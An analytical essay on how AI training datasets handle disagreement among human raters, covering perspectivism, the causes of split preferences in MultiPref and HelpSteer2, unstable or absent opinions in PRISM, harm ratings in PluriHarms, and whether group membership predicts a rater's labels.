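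It is harder to say what the procedure removed. It raised the share of ties from about 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues dropped all the tied pairs from the training data because they regard them as ambiguous and noisy. But Zhang and colleagues attributed more of the disagreement in these datasets to taste and unclear prompts than to mistakes. A higher win rate cannot show whether the removed disagreement was error, because the benchmarks do not measure how well the model serves the raters who dissented. HelpSteer2 also lacks rater identities, so the researchers grouped labels by their position in each item's list, and a "reliability score" for that dataset may not describe any one person.

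Huang and colleagues write that the latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". That is reasonable as a way of summarising votes, but the calculation still counts every departure from the estimated preference against the rater.

### Does a product need one answer?

A developer can accept that the dissenting raters made no mistake and still want to overrule them. A moderation filter has to remove a post or leave it up. Users reasonably expect the same treatment for the same request, and a rule that changes from one post to the next is hard to appeal against. Most language-processing models still produce a single label, as Ivey and colleagues acknowledge.

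This is a good argument for having one policy, but majority votes on individual items are a poor way to get one. Suppose 60% of a rater pool finds a certain kind of joke offensive. A random panel of five will label such a joke offensive 68% of the time, so two panels judging equivalent jokes will disagree 43% of the time. The dataset will then contain contradictory labels for cases where the developer wanted consistency.

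A written rule that raters apply would be more consistent, as would a fixed threshold, such as blocking any medical answer that at least 30% of raters consider dangerous. Every user would face the same policy, but the developer could apply the threshold only if the dataset still recorded how many raters had objected.

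## Why keep the labels of those who dissent?

One reason to keep dissenting labels is to count how many raters object. Perspectivism is the broader view that datasets and models should preserve raters' differing judgements instead of reducing them to one label. Its supporters give several reasons, few of which assume that everyone is right.

### From "crowd truth" to perspectivism

The argument for keeping dissenting labels began with a task that has little to do with morals. In *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), crowdworkers read medical sentences and chose the relation each one expressed between two terms. Every rater chose "treats" for a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Raters split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about people using the insecticide DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. Aroyo and Welty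 concluded that disagreement measures how clearly a sentence expresses a relation.

Aroyo and Welty's "Truth Is a Lie" lists seven "myths" about labelling, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that detailed guidelines improve labels. One set of guidelines told raters to assume that geographic relations never change. Raters who followed it agreed on a label that few readers would choose, because they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital based on a sentence about her getting away from it.

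Aroyo and Welty proposed "crowd truth", which records how many raters chose each interpretation. They also claimed that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. Their experiments don't support that claim, because the raters disagreed about what a sentence expresses, and their disagreement doesn't change whether antibiotics cure typhus. Tying truth to consensus is also an odd way to defend dissenters, because it makes the majority right almost by definition.

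Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, named the approach "data perspectivism" and extended it to medicine. They replaced the division between subjective and objective tasks with a spectrum, from judgements nearly everyone shares to those on which people often differ. Difficult diagnoses can fall at the low-agreement end. They cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides.

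*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" to cover disagreement, subjectivity and cases with several plausible answers. The term avoids presuming that someone has made a mistake, but it groups together situations that may call for different treatment. By then the idea had a research community, and NLPerspectives, a workshop on the subject, has met every year since 2022.

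Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) published a revision of the 2021 paper under the same title. Both papers distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many labels for each item and then reduce them to one, for example by a weighted vote. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels when they train or test a model. Weak perspectivism is therefore compatible even with the Dawid–Skene method.

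This distinction is about what researchers do with labels, but later writers have also used it to describe beliefs about truth. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of reactions to political images, weak perspectivism is the view that a correct answer exists. Strong perspectivism is the view that several valid answers coexist and that correctness is relative to a group, at least for evaluative tasks. But a developer can keep every label without believing that several answers are valid. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. A hospital could train a model on all 13 sets of labels and still believe that each image has one correct diagnosis.

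### Four reasons to keep dissenting labels

**Dissent may be a sign that an item is ambiguous or hard to judge.** Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call disagreement "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence about how far to trust a judgement. A developer who learns that raters disagreed heavily about one type of post has a reason to trust a hate-speech filter less on posts of that type, even if the dissenters are wrong.

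A developer needs enough raters per item to see the disagreement. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers became stable only with about 15 raters per sentence. If a rater pool divides 60/40 on an item, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time.

**Dissenters may see harms that others miss.** Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who notices a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Suppose one rater in ten has this knowledge. In a random panel of five, a majority would spot the risk less than 1% of the time, but at least one rater would spot it 41% of the time.

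Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the same reasoning to social knowledge, using standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy which holds that people in marginalised groups can come to understand aspects of their situation that others overlook. A Black woman in the United States may recognise that "strong Black woman", which sounds like praise, can be a harmful stereotype. People gain a standpoint by thinking critically about oppression and resisting it with others, so belonging to the group is not enough, and outsiders can gain the standpoint too. Hiring more raters from the group may therefore fail to supply the missing knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnering with community leaders and advocacy groups, but a developer would then have to decide which ones to trust.

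One argument for keeping a dissenting label is that the rater noticed a harm the majority missed, which means the majority is mistaken. This argument has the same structure as the error view, with a different estimate of which raters are reliable. Someone who accepts it should want the better-informed label to replace the majority's. Keeping it beside the majority's as one more perspective would be a poor result for the person who noticed the harm.

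**People whom a system affects have a claim to be counted.** A moderation rule applies both to those who object to it and to those who like it. Basile and colleagues warn that majority labels can turn a dominant group's opinion into seemingly objective advice. The claim to be counted does not depend on being right, and neither does the authority that Coyne describes. Keeping raters' dissenting labels respects this claim only if the developer chose those raters to reflect the people affected.

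The 2025 position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank) argues that researchers should preserve variation in labels for its own sake, because it embodies the plurality of human values. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. In the paper's history of language processing, researchers first treated varied labels as noise, then as a signal that could improve performance. Xu and colleagues exclude plain errors, such as misread instructions, from the variation they want to preserve. Their view has a practical advantage, because a developer who keeps dissent only to improve accuracy has no reason to keep it when accuracy stops improving.

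The paper gives little argument for the claim that variation has value in itself. Suppose raters once disagreed about whether landlords may turn away tenants because of their race, but now all agree that landlords may not. There is less variation, but it is hard to see what anyone has lost. It is more plausible that people matter in themselves and that developers owe them a hearing. Xu and colleagues also describe plurality as a "guiding design principle", a more modest claim that the example does not undermine.

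**Aggregated labels hide a choice that others should be able to inspect.** Someone decides which raters to hire and how to combine their answers, but the finished dataset often contains only the combined labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and described relying on a single truth as a choice about governance. If a developer publishes individual labels, outsiders can combine them by a different rule and see what changes. NVIDIA later published the individual labels for HelpSteer2, which originally had only average scores.

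Xu and colleagues compare keeping dissenters' labels to a court publishing its dissenting opinions. The majority's ruling is binding, but later judges can draw on the dissents. A company could likewise treat dissent as error, train its model on the majority label, and still publish the labels it discarded. This is therefore the easiest of the four arguments for a developer to accept. It also helps dissenters the least, because the model would behave exactly as before.

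### Does disagreement mean that several answers are legitimate?

People can disagree even when a question has only one correct answer. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study by Schaekermann and colleagues that found a disagreement rate of over 50% in identifying Parkinson's disease. Structured group discussion did not remove all of the disagreement, even though each patient either had the disease or didn't. Disagreement that survives careful discussion therefore doesn't prove that there are several correct answers.

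Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying father that the family business has failed. One response advises her to tell him, and another advises her to spare him the news. Raters split evenly between the two. A developer wants to say that both choices are legitimate, but that claim could mean several things.

According to moral relativism, right and wrong depend on the standards of a culture or group. Ashton (2020) describes the parallel view about knowledge, that different standards of justification can apply in different times, places and cultures. If raters come from communities with different customs about death, a relativist can say that each choice is correct by the standards of the rater's own community. On this view, there is no further fact about which response is better.

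A value pluralist thinks that honesty and kindness both matter regardless of culture, and that there may be no correct way to rank them when they conflict. Both responses could then be right. But a pluralist can still say that some responses are wrong. A response that advised the user to tell her father in order to hurt him would serve neither value, even if some raters preferred it.

Reasonable people can disagree even if there is only one right answer. Half of the raters may be mistaken, but the question is hard, and people with different experiences of illness and family can reach either conclusion without being careless or unfair. Both choices are legitimate in this sense, and a developer with a firm opinion about which is better may still doubt that she should settle the matter for everyone.

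The arguments for keeping dissent require less than relativism:

| Reason to keep dissent | What has to be true | Does it require several right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the item | Raters are responding to something in the item | No |
| Harms that others miss | Some dissenters know more than the majority | No, it assumes that the majority is wrong |
| A claim to be counted | The system affects the dissenters, and their disagreement is reasonable | No |
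| A choice open to inspection | Someone chose how to combine the labels | No |
| Plurality as an end in itself | Differences in people's values are worth preserving for their own sake | Not strictly, but value pluralism is its most natural basis |

Relativism would weaken the argument about unseen harms. If a majority sees nothing wrong with a slur, and correctness depends on each group's standards, then the majority is right by its own standards and has overlooked nothing. The people the slur targets could say only that their standards differ. Relativism also makes it hard to argue that a majority ought to count dissenters when its own standards don't require it.

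Philosophers have separated pluralism from relativism in other debates. Mazzocchi (2022), in *Valuing Epistemic Heritage without Embracing Relativism*, defends a broad pluralism about knowledge and denies that it requires a relativist starting point. Researchers who study raters have been less careful. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, examined the field's assumptions about why raters disagree. Fazelpour and Fleisher credit them with noticing the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They reject that assumption because dissent can also help people find the right answer to a difficult factual question.

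### Disagreement that comes from the job

Keeping dissenting labels also assumes that they reflect what raters think. Xu and Jurgens cite Valette (2024) for the criticism that detailed labelling schemes may inflate disagreement, because raters who work in poor conditions become less consistent. A tired rater using a five-point scale might give a response a 3 in the morning and a 4 in the evening. If a rested rater gives it a 3 both times, a researcher may mistake fatigue caused by bad working conditions for moral diversity.

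The best reply to Valette is that poor conditions also produce false agreement. Munir and colleagues describe precarious workers who give the answers they think a client wants, because honest ones could cost them money. A developer who deletes dissenting labels keeps these answers and may reward the raters who gave them. Valette's point is therefore a weak argument for majority voting, though a good one for better pay and shorter shifts.

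Basile and colleagues accept that some disagreement in a perspectivist dataset will come from inattention, and they list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem. They recommend collecting raters' confidence in each label and reporting their pay, their instructions and how long the work took. These records would help outsiders find suspicious labels. A more direct check is to give raters some of the same items again after a rest, since there is little reason to preserve a view that disappears overnight.

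Cost remains a problem despite this reply. Collecting 15 labels per item takes 15 times as much work as collecting one. If a developer cuts pay or raises quotas to get them, the extra labels will contain more of the noise that Valette describes.

### When the dissenter is prejudiced

Suppose four raters mark a response as harmful because it advises an employer not to hire Roma applicants, and a fifth marks it as good advice. The fifth rater has read it carefully, gives the same answer a week later, and passes every attention check. None of the usual tests for error would remove his label, and a perspectivist who wants to preserve sincere dissent seems committed to keeping it.

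His label is useful to anyone studying prejudice, because it shows that some people hold this view. But it is poor evidence that the response is ambiguous, and he has not noticed a harm that the others missed. It is harder to decide whether he has a claim to be counted, because the system affects him too.

One answer is to distinguish the fifth rater's interests from his opinions about how others should be treated. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar distinction between personal and external preferences. The rater is entitled to a chatbot that helps him find a job as well as it helps anyone else, but that doesn't entitle him to influence whether it helps Roma applicants.

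Majorities can be prejudiced too. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which raters' racial attitudes correlate with how toxic they consider African American English. Where such attitudes are common, a majority vote will build them into the official labels and delete the objections. Removing minority views therefore doesn't protect against prejudice, and it can make prejudice harder to detect. Basile and colleagues point to experiments that used individual labels to group like-minded raters and look for bias, which is impossible once the labels are aggregated. A developer can keep the fifth rater's label in the dataset for this purpose without training the model to satisfy him.

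That still requires a rule about which views may influence the model. Fazelpour and Fleisher write that not all minority positions "merit preservation", and they suggest asking raters to justify their labels. If the fifth rater relies on a false claim about crime, a reviewer can check the claim and give his label less weight. This works less well for a rater who merely dislikes Roma people, because he offers no factual claim to check. Asking for justifications also favours articulate raters, since someone who recognises an insult may struggle to explain it.

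Another possible limit is to keep a dissenting view only if enough raters share it. Aroyo and Welty come close to this when they label as low quality a rater who consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other rater. They first exclude the least clear sentences, so that difficult items don't count against raters. The rule removes many careless raters, but it would also remove a lone expert and keep several raters who share a prejudice. A rule that counted only views held by at least 10% of raters would also protect a prejudice held by 20% and exclude a religious minority of 2%.

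It is easier to defend a limit based on content, under which no label may influence the model if it depends on denying other people equal standing. This rule excludes the fifth rater's view however many people share it, but borderline cases are hard to judge. Suppose a religious rater marks a response as harmful because it describes same-sex marriage as morally good. Some people would call this prejudice, and others reasonable disagreement about sexual ethics. The people applying the rule will disagree about such cases for the same reasons the raters do.

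The developer is most likely to decide where acceptable disagreement ends, because it already writes the instructions for raters. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) summarises a distinction by Röttger and colleagues between prescriptive labelling, which assumes one correct label, and descriptive labelling, which allows several valid interpretations. A developer could use prescriptive instructions for discrimination in hiring and descriptive ones for jokes about marriage, but then its own staff would decide which moral questions are open. Anti-discrimination law could settle some cases with more public authority, although laws differ between countries and some are themselves discriminatory. A representative public body could decide the rest, provided it cannot vote to exclude the minorities that the limit on disagreement is meant to protect.

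Counting labels cannot set the limit, because the limit determines which labels to count. Philosophers of science have a similar problem in deciding which values may influence research. One approach, discussed in *The new demarcation problem*, makes the answer depend on ethical justification. Xu and Jurgens find that work on fairness among raters has mostly avoided this step. Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts each group's labels, without arguing about which labels it should follow. A developer who sets a limit has to make that argument openly and apply the limit as strictly to the majority's labels as to the dissenters'.

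## How much disagreement is error, how much is taste and how much is moral difference?

A developer who wants to remove mistakes but keep moral disagreement needs to know how much of each a dataset contains. Mistakes do not explain all disagreement, even in tasks that leave little room for taste. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreements often persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and showed more of the surrounding text. If the disagreements had been random slips, most of the answers would have clustered around one judgement.

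Raters comparing two chatbot responses have many more reasons to disagree, because a response can be too long, too blunt or too cautious as well as wrong.

### Why raters prefer different responses

Zhang and colleagues, who found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, also looked for the causes. They studied 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten:

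| Cause | What raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
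| Refusals: safety | Whether safety is a good reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A flaw in a response that some raters missed or thought minor | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because a pair can have several causes.

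Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref pair, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. In a pair where the dispute is about safety, one response answers a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other rejects it. Across MultiPref, disputes about length affect roughly 15% of pairs and disputes about safety roughly 6%. In HelpSteer2, length affects about 11% and safety none. Most of the disagreement in these two datasets is therefore about taste, and a developer who preserved all of it for the sake of moral diversity would mainly be preserving different preferences about length and formatting.

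These figures depend on the prompts, however, because raters can't disagree about whether to refuse a dangerous request if they never see one. The list also has no category for two responses that give morally different advice, as in the example of the dying father and the family business. Such a dispute would have to go under another heading, so the safety figures may understate moral disagreement.

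Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement, and that over 75% of disagreements are "influenced by" factors such as complexity, length or different readings of an unclear prompt. "Influenced by" is a weaker claim than "caused by". Almost any two responses differ in length, so a researcher looking for a reason why raters disagreed can usually find one. Comparing the disputed pairs with pairs on which raters agreed would show whether length differences are more common in the disputed ones.

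The error category covers hallucinations and other faults in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. It can't show when a rater clicked on the wrong response, because that leaves no trace in the text. The 14% and 24% are therefore estimates of how often a flawed response contributed to a split, and the share of labels that raters gave by mistake could be higher or lower.

Classifying the causes of disagreement also takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They agreed more than the original raters did, but one researcher could still easily see a matter of taste where another saw a mistake. With samples of about 100 pairs, a figure of 38% also has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. The exact proportions are therefore uncertain, though the conclusion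 that length matters more than safety is secure for these datasets.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record no preference at all, contrary to the assumption so far that raters preferred the responses they chose. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

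Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories. They illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. A few raters scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the researchers classified 44 cases where the scores were far apart:

| Category | What lies behind the label | Example of one rater's scores out of 100 | Cases | What to do with it |
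|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A confusing task or a careless reading | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen raters |
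| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | Train on it and preserve differences between raters |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of the contradictions that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. The researchers included a case only if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded everyone who gave similar scores both times. The 57% therefore doesn't show what share of PRISM ratings, or of labels in general, lack an opinion behind them, and they say that their method can't estimate that share.

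It is also hard to tell how common contradictions are in PRISM. The main analysis counts 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 pairs with very similar prompts, or 20%. A robustness check in the appendix, using the same similarity threshold, counts about 24,000 among 44,000, or 55%. Neither figure cleanly measures how often raters contradict themselves. The researchers checked the 136 pairs and found only 65 in which both the prompts and the responses were identical. In the others, the rater had scored different responses and may have had good reason to score them differently.

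The categories depend heavily on which preferences and arguments the researchers could imagine. They classified a contradiction as a non-attitude if they couldn't think of any reasonable preference about that content, and as a constructed preference if they could think of good arguments for both a high and a low score. A rater who moved the slider carelessly would produce the same scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent. That makes carelessness less likely to explain all the inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether carelessness caused any particular contradiction.

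The non-attitudes among the 44 cases included all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, and seven of the eight factual questions. Only four cases had ethical or political content, of which three were constructed preferences and one was a genuine preference. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people often lack stable opinions on the value judgements that matter most for alignment. That may be true, and decades of survey research support it, but four cases can't confirm it. The clearest non-attitudes in PRISM are ratings of replies to pleasantries, such as "Hi there!" in response to "Hello", and a developer could discard those ratings without removing anyone's moral views.

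### What a second round of labels can show

To find out whether labels reflect stable opinions, a developer can ask raters the same question again. Suppose 60% of labels favour response A and 40% favour response B. As with the hesitant rater and the divided public, this could happen in two ways:

- Every rater is undecided and picks A with a probability of 0.6 each time. The chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so repeat answers agree 52% of the time.
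- 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. Repeat answers agree 100% of the time.

One round of labels can't distinguish these cases, because two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time in both. Collecting labels from a thousand more people would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. If R is how often raters agree with themselves and I is how often they agree with each other, the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people is

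(R − I) / (1 − I)

This assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's own leaning. In the example, I is 0.52. If R were 0.80, stable differences would account for 0.28/0.48, or 58%, of the disagreement, and wavering for the rest.

The share of disagreement that reflects stable differences between raters depends heavily on R, the rate at which raters agree with themselves when a question is repeated. Developers rarely measure it. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they contradicted themselves around 25% of the time, as the raters studied by Abercrombie and colleagues did, R would be about 0.75 and only about 9% of their disagreement would reflect stable differences. If they agreed with themselves 95% of the time, 82% of it would. The tasks were too different to apply the 25% figure to InstructGPT. But a developer who has never repeated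 a question can't rule out either result, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same rater seldom judges the same output twice.

Repeating a few questions is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their answers. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch many people who answer at random. But a rater who agrees with herself 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100% on 20 repeats. Pooling the results from many raters gives a much better estimate of consistency for the dataset than for any one rater.

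Someone who picks A three times out of four is giving unstable answers but has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. But if a rater's choices depend on which response appears first, the model would learn something about the layout of the page. Repeating a question in the same form won't reveal this, so the developer also has to reverse the order or change the wording.

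### Consistent answers to different questions

Retesting can't detect what Coyne calls fragmentation, where raters answer different questions, if each rater interprets the instructions the same way every time. Suppose a user writes that she has just lost her job. Response A explains how to claim unemployment benefit, and response B offers sympathy and asks how she is coping. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and prefers A, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and prefers B. Each will repeat their choice when retested, so they will look like people with firmly held opposing values.

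Two raters who choose different responses may disagree only about what a word in the question means. If the developer asked which response contains more useful information, both might choose A, and if asked which is kinder, both might choose B. Psychologists call it "measurement non-invariance" when a question works differently for different people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy is to improve the question, whereas personalising the model for each rater would build the misunderstanding into the model. To detect the problem, they recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or using statistical tests to find questions that otherwise similar people from different groups answer differently.

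A disagreement about what "helpful" means sometimes reflects values. The rater who prefers sympathy may think that a person in distress deserves comfort before advice, and would say so if the instructions asked which response the user ought to receive. An interview could reveal this reason, which the label doesn't record.

Errors can also persist when raters are retested. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds will approve the same bad medical advice every time. A repeat-answer rate of 100% therefore rules out wavering as a cause of disagreement, but the disagreement could still come from misunderstanding, false beliefs, taste or moral difference.

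### Judgements of harm

General preference datasets contain few moral disputes, so researchers have built datasets to find them. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. A question about today's weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top.

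To get borderline cases for PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 risky prompts, from harmless to clearly dangerous. They then selected 150 of these, 84% of them from the middle of the range. People disagreed more about prompts of intermediate to high harm than about those near the harmless end. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Because Li and colleagues sought out borderline prompts, the amount of disagreement in PluriHarms doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

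Ratings varied much more with the content of the prompt than with the rater's background. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, accounted for about 27% of the variance. Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings on average, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones.

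At least some of the other differences between raters reflect consistent differences in judgement rather than noise. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead and about 26 when it was given no ratings. People's past judgements therefore contain information about their later ones that the group average lacks, which would not happen if raters differed only through random slips.

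Some of that information may be about how people use a scale. Suppose two raters rank all 150 prompts the same way by harmfulness, but one scores every prompt 20 points higher. A model could learn this habit from a few examples and predict both raters' scores better, even though they agree about which prompts are worse. The difference would matter only if the developer refused every prompt above a fixed score. Comparing the raters' rankings would help separate such habits from real differences about what is harmful.

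### Do changes in wording reverse moral judgements?

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test how much ratings depend on phrasing. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and compared how each person rated the two prompts in each pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for help raising a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

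The 16.7% measures instability only if the paired prompts were equivalent, which a single researcher decided. The rate was only 5% for the pair about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, but 24.2% for the reactor pair and 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software. On average, raters scored the second reactor prompt 15 points lower than the first, perhaps because wanting more power from a reactor seemed less alarming than wanting a rapid rise in reactivity. One of the software prompts included the phrase "without exploiting them", and the other asked for detailed steps. A careful reader could reasonably score the two prompts in either pair differently, so 16.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often wording alone moved a rating by that much. The estimate also comes from only three pairs.

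Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistent raters are also more permissive, their influence won't average out as a dataset grows, and safety training on everyone's labels will make a model more permissive than the most reliable raters would want.

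But "inconsistent" here describes ratings of different prompts, because no rater judged the same PluriHarms prompt twice. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as harm to children, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do overall, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

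Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues deliberately included a range. Suppose one rater gives 5 to a parent's question about online safety and 95 to a request for ways to gain a child's trust online. Another gives both prompts 90 because both involve risks to children. By this measure, the first rater is less consistent, even though she has drawn an important distinction. This may also explain why the raters classed as consistent were stricter, since people who react strongly to any mention of a dangerous subject will give high ratings to every prompt on that theme.

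The 18.6% is uncertain for other reasons too. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, which would be 11% of the 150 in the dataset, though the appendix doesn't give the total behind the percentage. Using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. With so many borderline prompts, removing half of the raters at random would probably change some verdicts too, and comparing the results would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

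### Disagreement that a forced choice creates

A question's format can also make raters seem more divided than they are. Malaysia's independence could reasonably date from 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If raters have to choose between a response that says 1957 and one that says 1963, they may split evenly, although all of them would accept either.

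*Hidden Consensus* tests this idea by dropping the forced choice. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether responses to 107 prompts about local issues were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged each response separately. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more people. A procedure that picks one winner would discard the other acceptable responses, which the paper calls "preference-validity compression".

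The 79% shows that participants accepted responses fairly readily, but it can't show that the accepted responses reflected different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval.

The paper also reports that picking a winner for each prompt makes the responses in position A look far more popular than they were. They won 57 prompts, compared with 36 for B and 14 for C, although all three positions had majority approval about equally often. Ties are common with only three people judging each response, and the paper allows for an arbitrary rule to break them. If approval were random and ties went to the earliest letter, A would win about 56 prompts, B about 31 and C about 19. A tie-breaking rule could therefore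 produce most of A's lead.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence than either count. Everyone had to explain briefly why each response was acceptable or not, and the paper gives examples of people accepting a losing response for coherent local or practical reasons. An explanation can show whether a disagreement comes from a factual mistake or a difference in values, which scores alone can't show.

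Asking raters whether each response is acceptable, even without asking them to explain, separates two kinds of disagreement that an ordinary comparison between A and B records in the same way. In the first, the raters prefer different responses but accept either, so the developer can give everyone the same answer and nobody has much cause to complain. In the second, one rater rejects the response that the other prefers, so somebody will receive an answer they consider unacceptable.

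## Do raters disagree along lines of group, culture and belief?

If some raters consistently reject the responses that others prefer, a developer may look for an explanation in their age, race, religion or politics, and may try to include each view in the dataset by hiring enough people from each group. Whether this works depends on two easily confused questions: whether groups differ in their average ratings, and how well a person's group predicts that person's own rating.

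Suppose 60% of older raters and 40% of younger raters find a joke offensive. The averages are 20 percentage points apart, but a developer who guesses each rater's answer from their age will be wrong 40% of the time. Two older raters will agree 52% of the time, and an older and a younger rater will agree 48% of the time. If the groups are the same size, age accounts for only 4% of the variance in the answers.

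Inferring a person's view from a group's average is a form of the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic warning in 1950, using the example of American states, where those with more immigrants had higher literacy rates even though immigrants themselves were less likely to be literate. The states' rates were higher because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was already high. Xu and Jurgens apply the same warning to raters.

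### Beliefs, politics and identity

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including questions from a scale of racist beliefs that covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

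For the anti-Black posts, beliefs were a much better guide to a rater's average offensiveness score than race or gender:

| Rater characteristic | Association with higher offensiveness scores | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative rather than liberal politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
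| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

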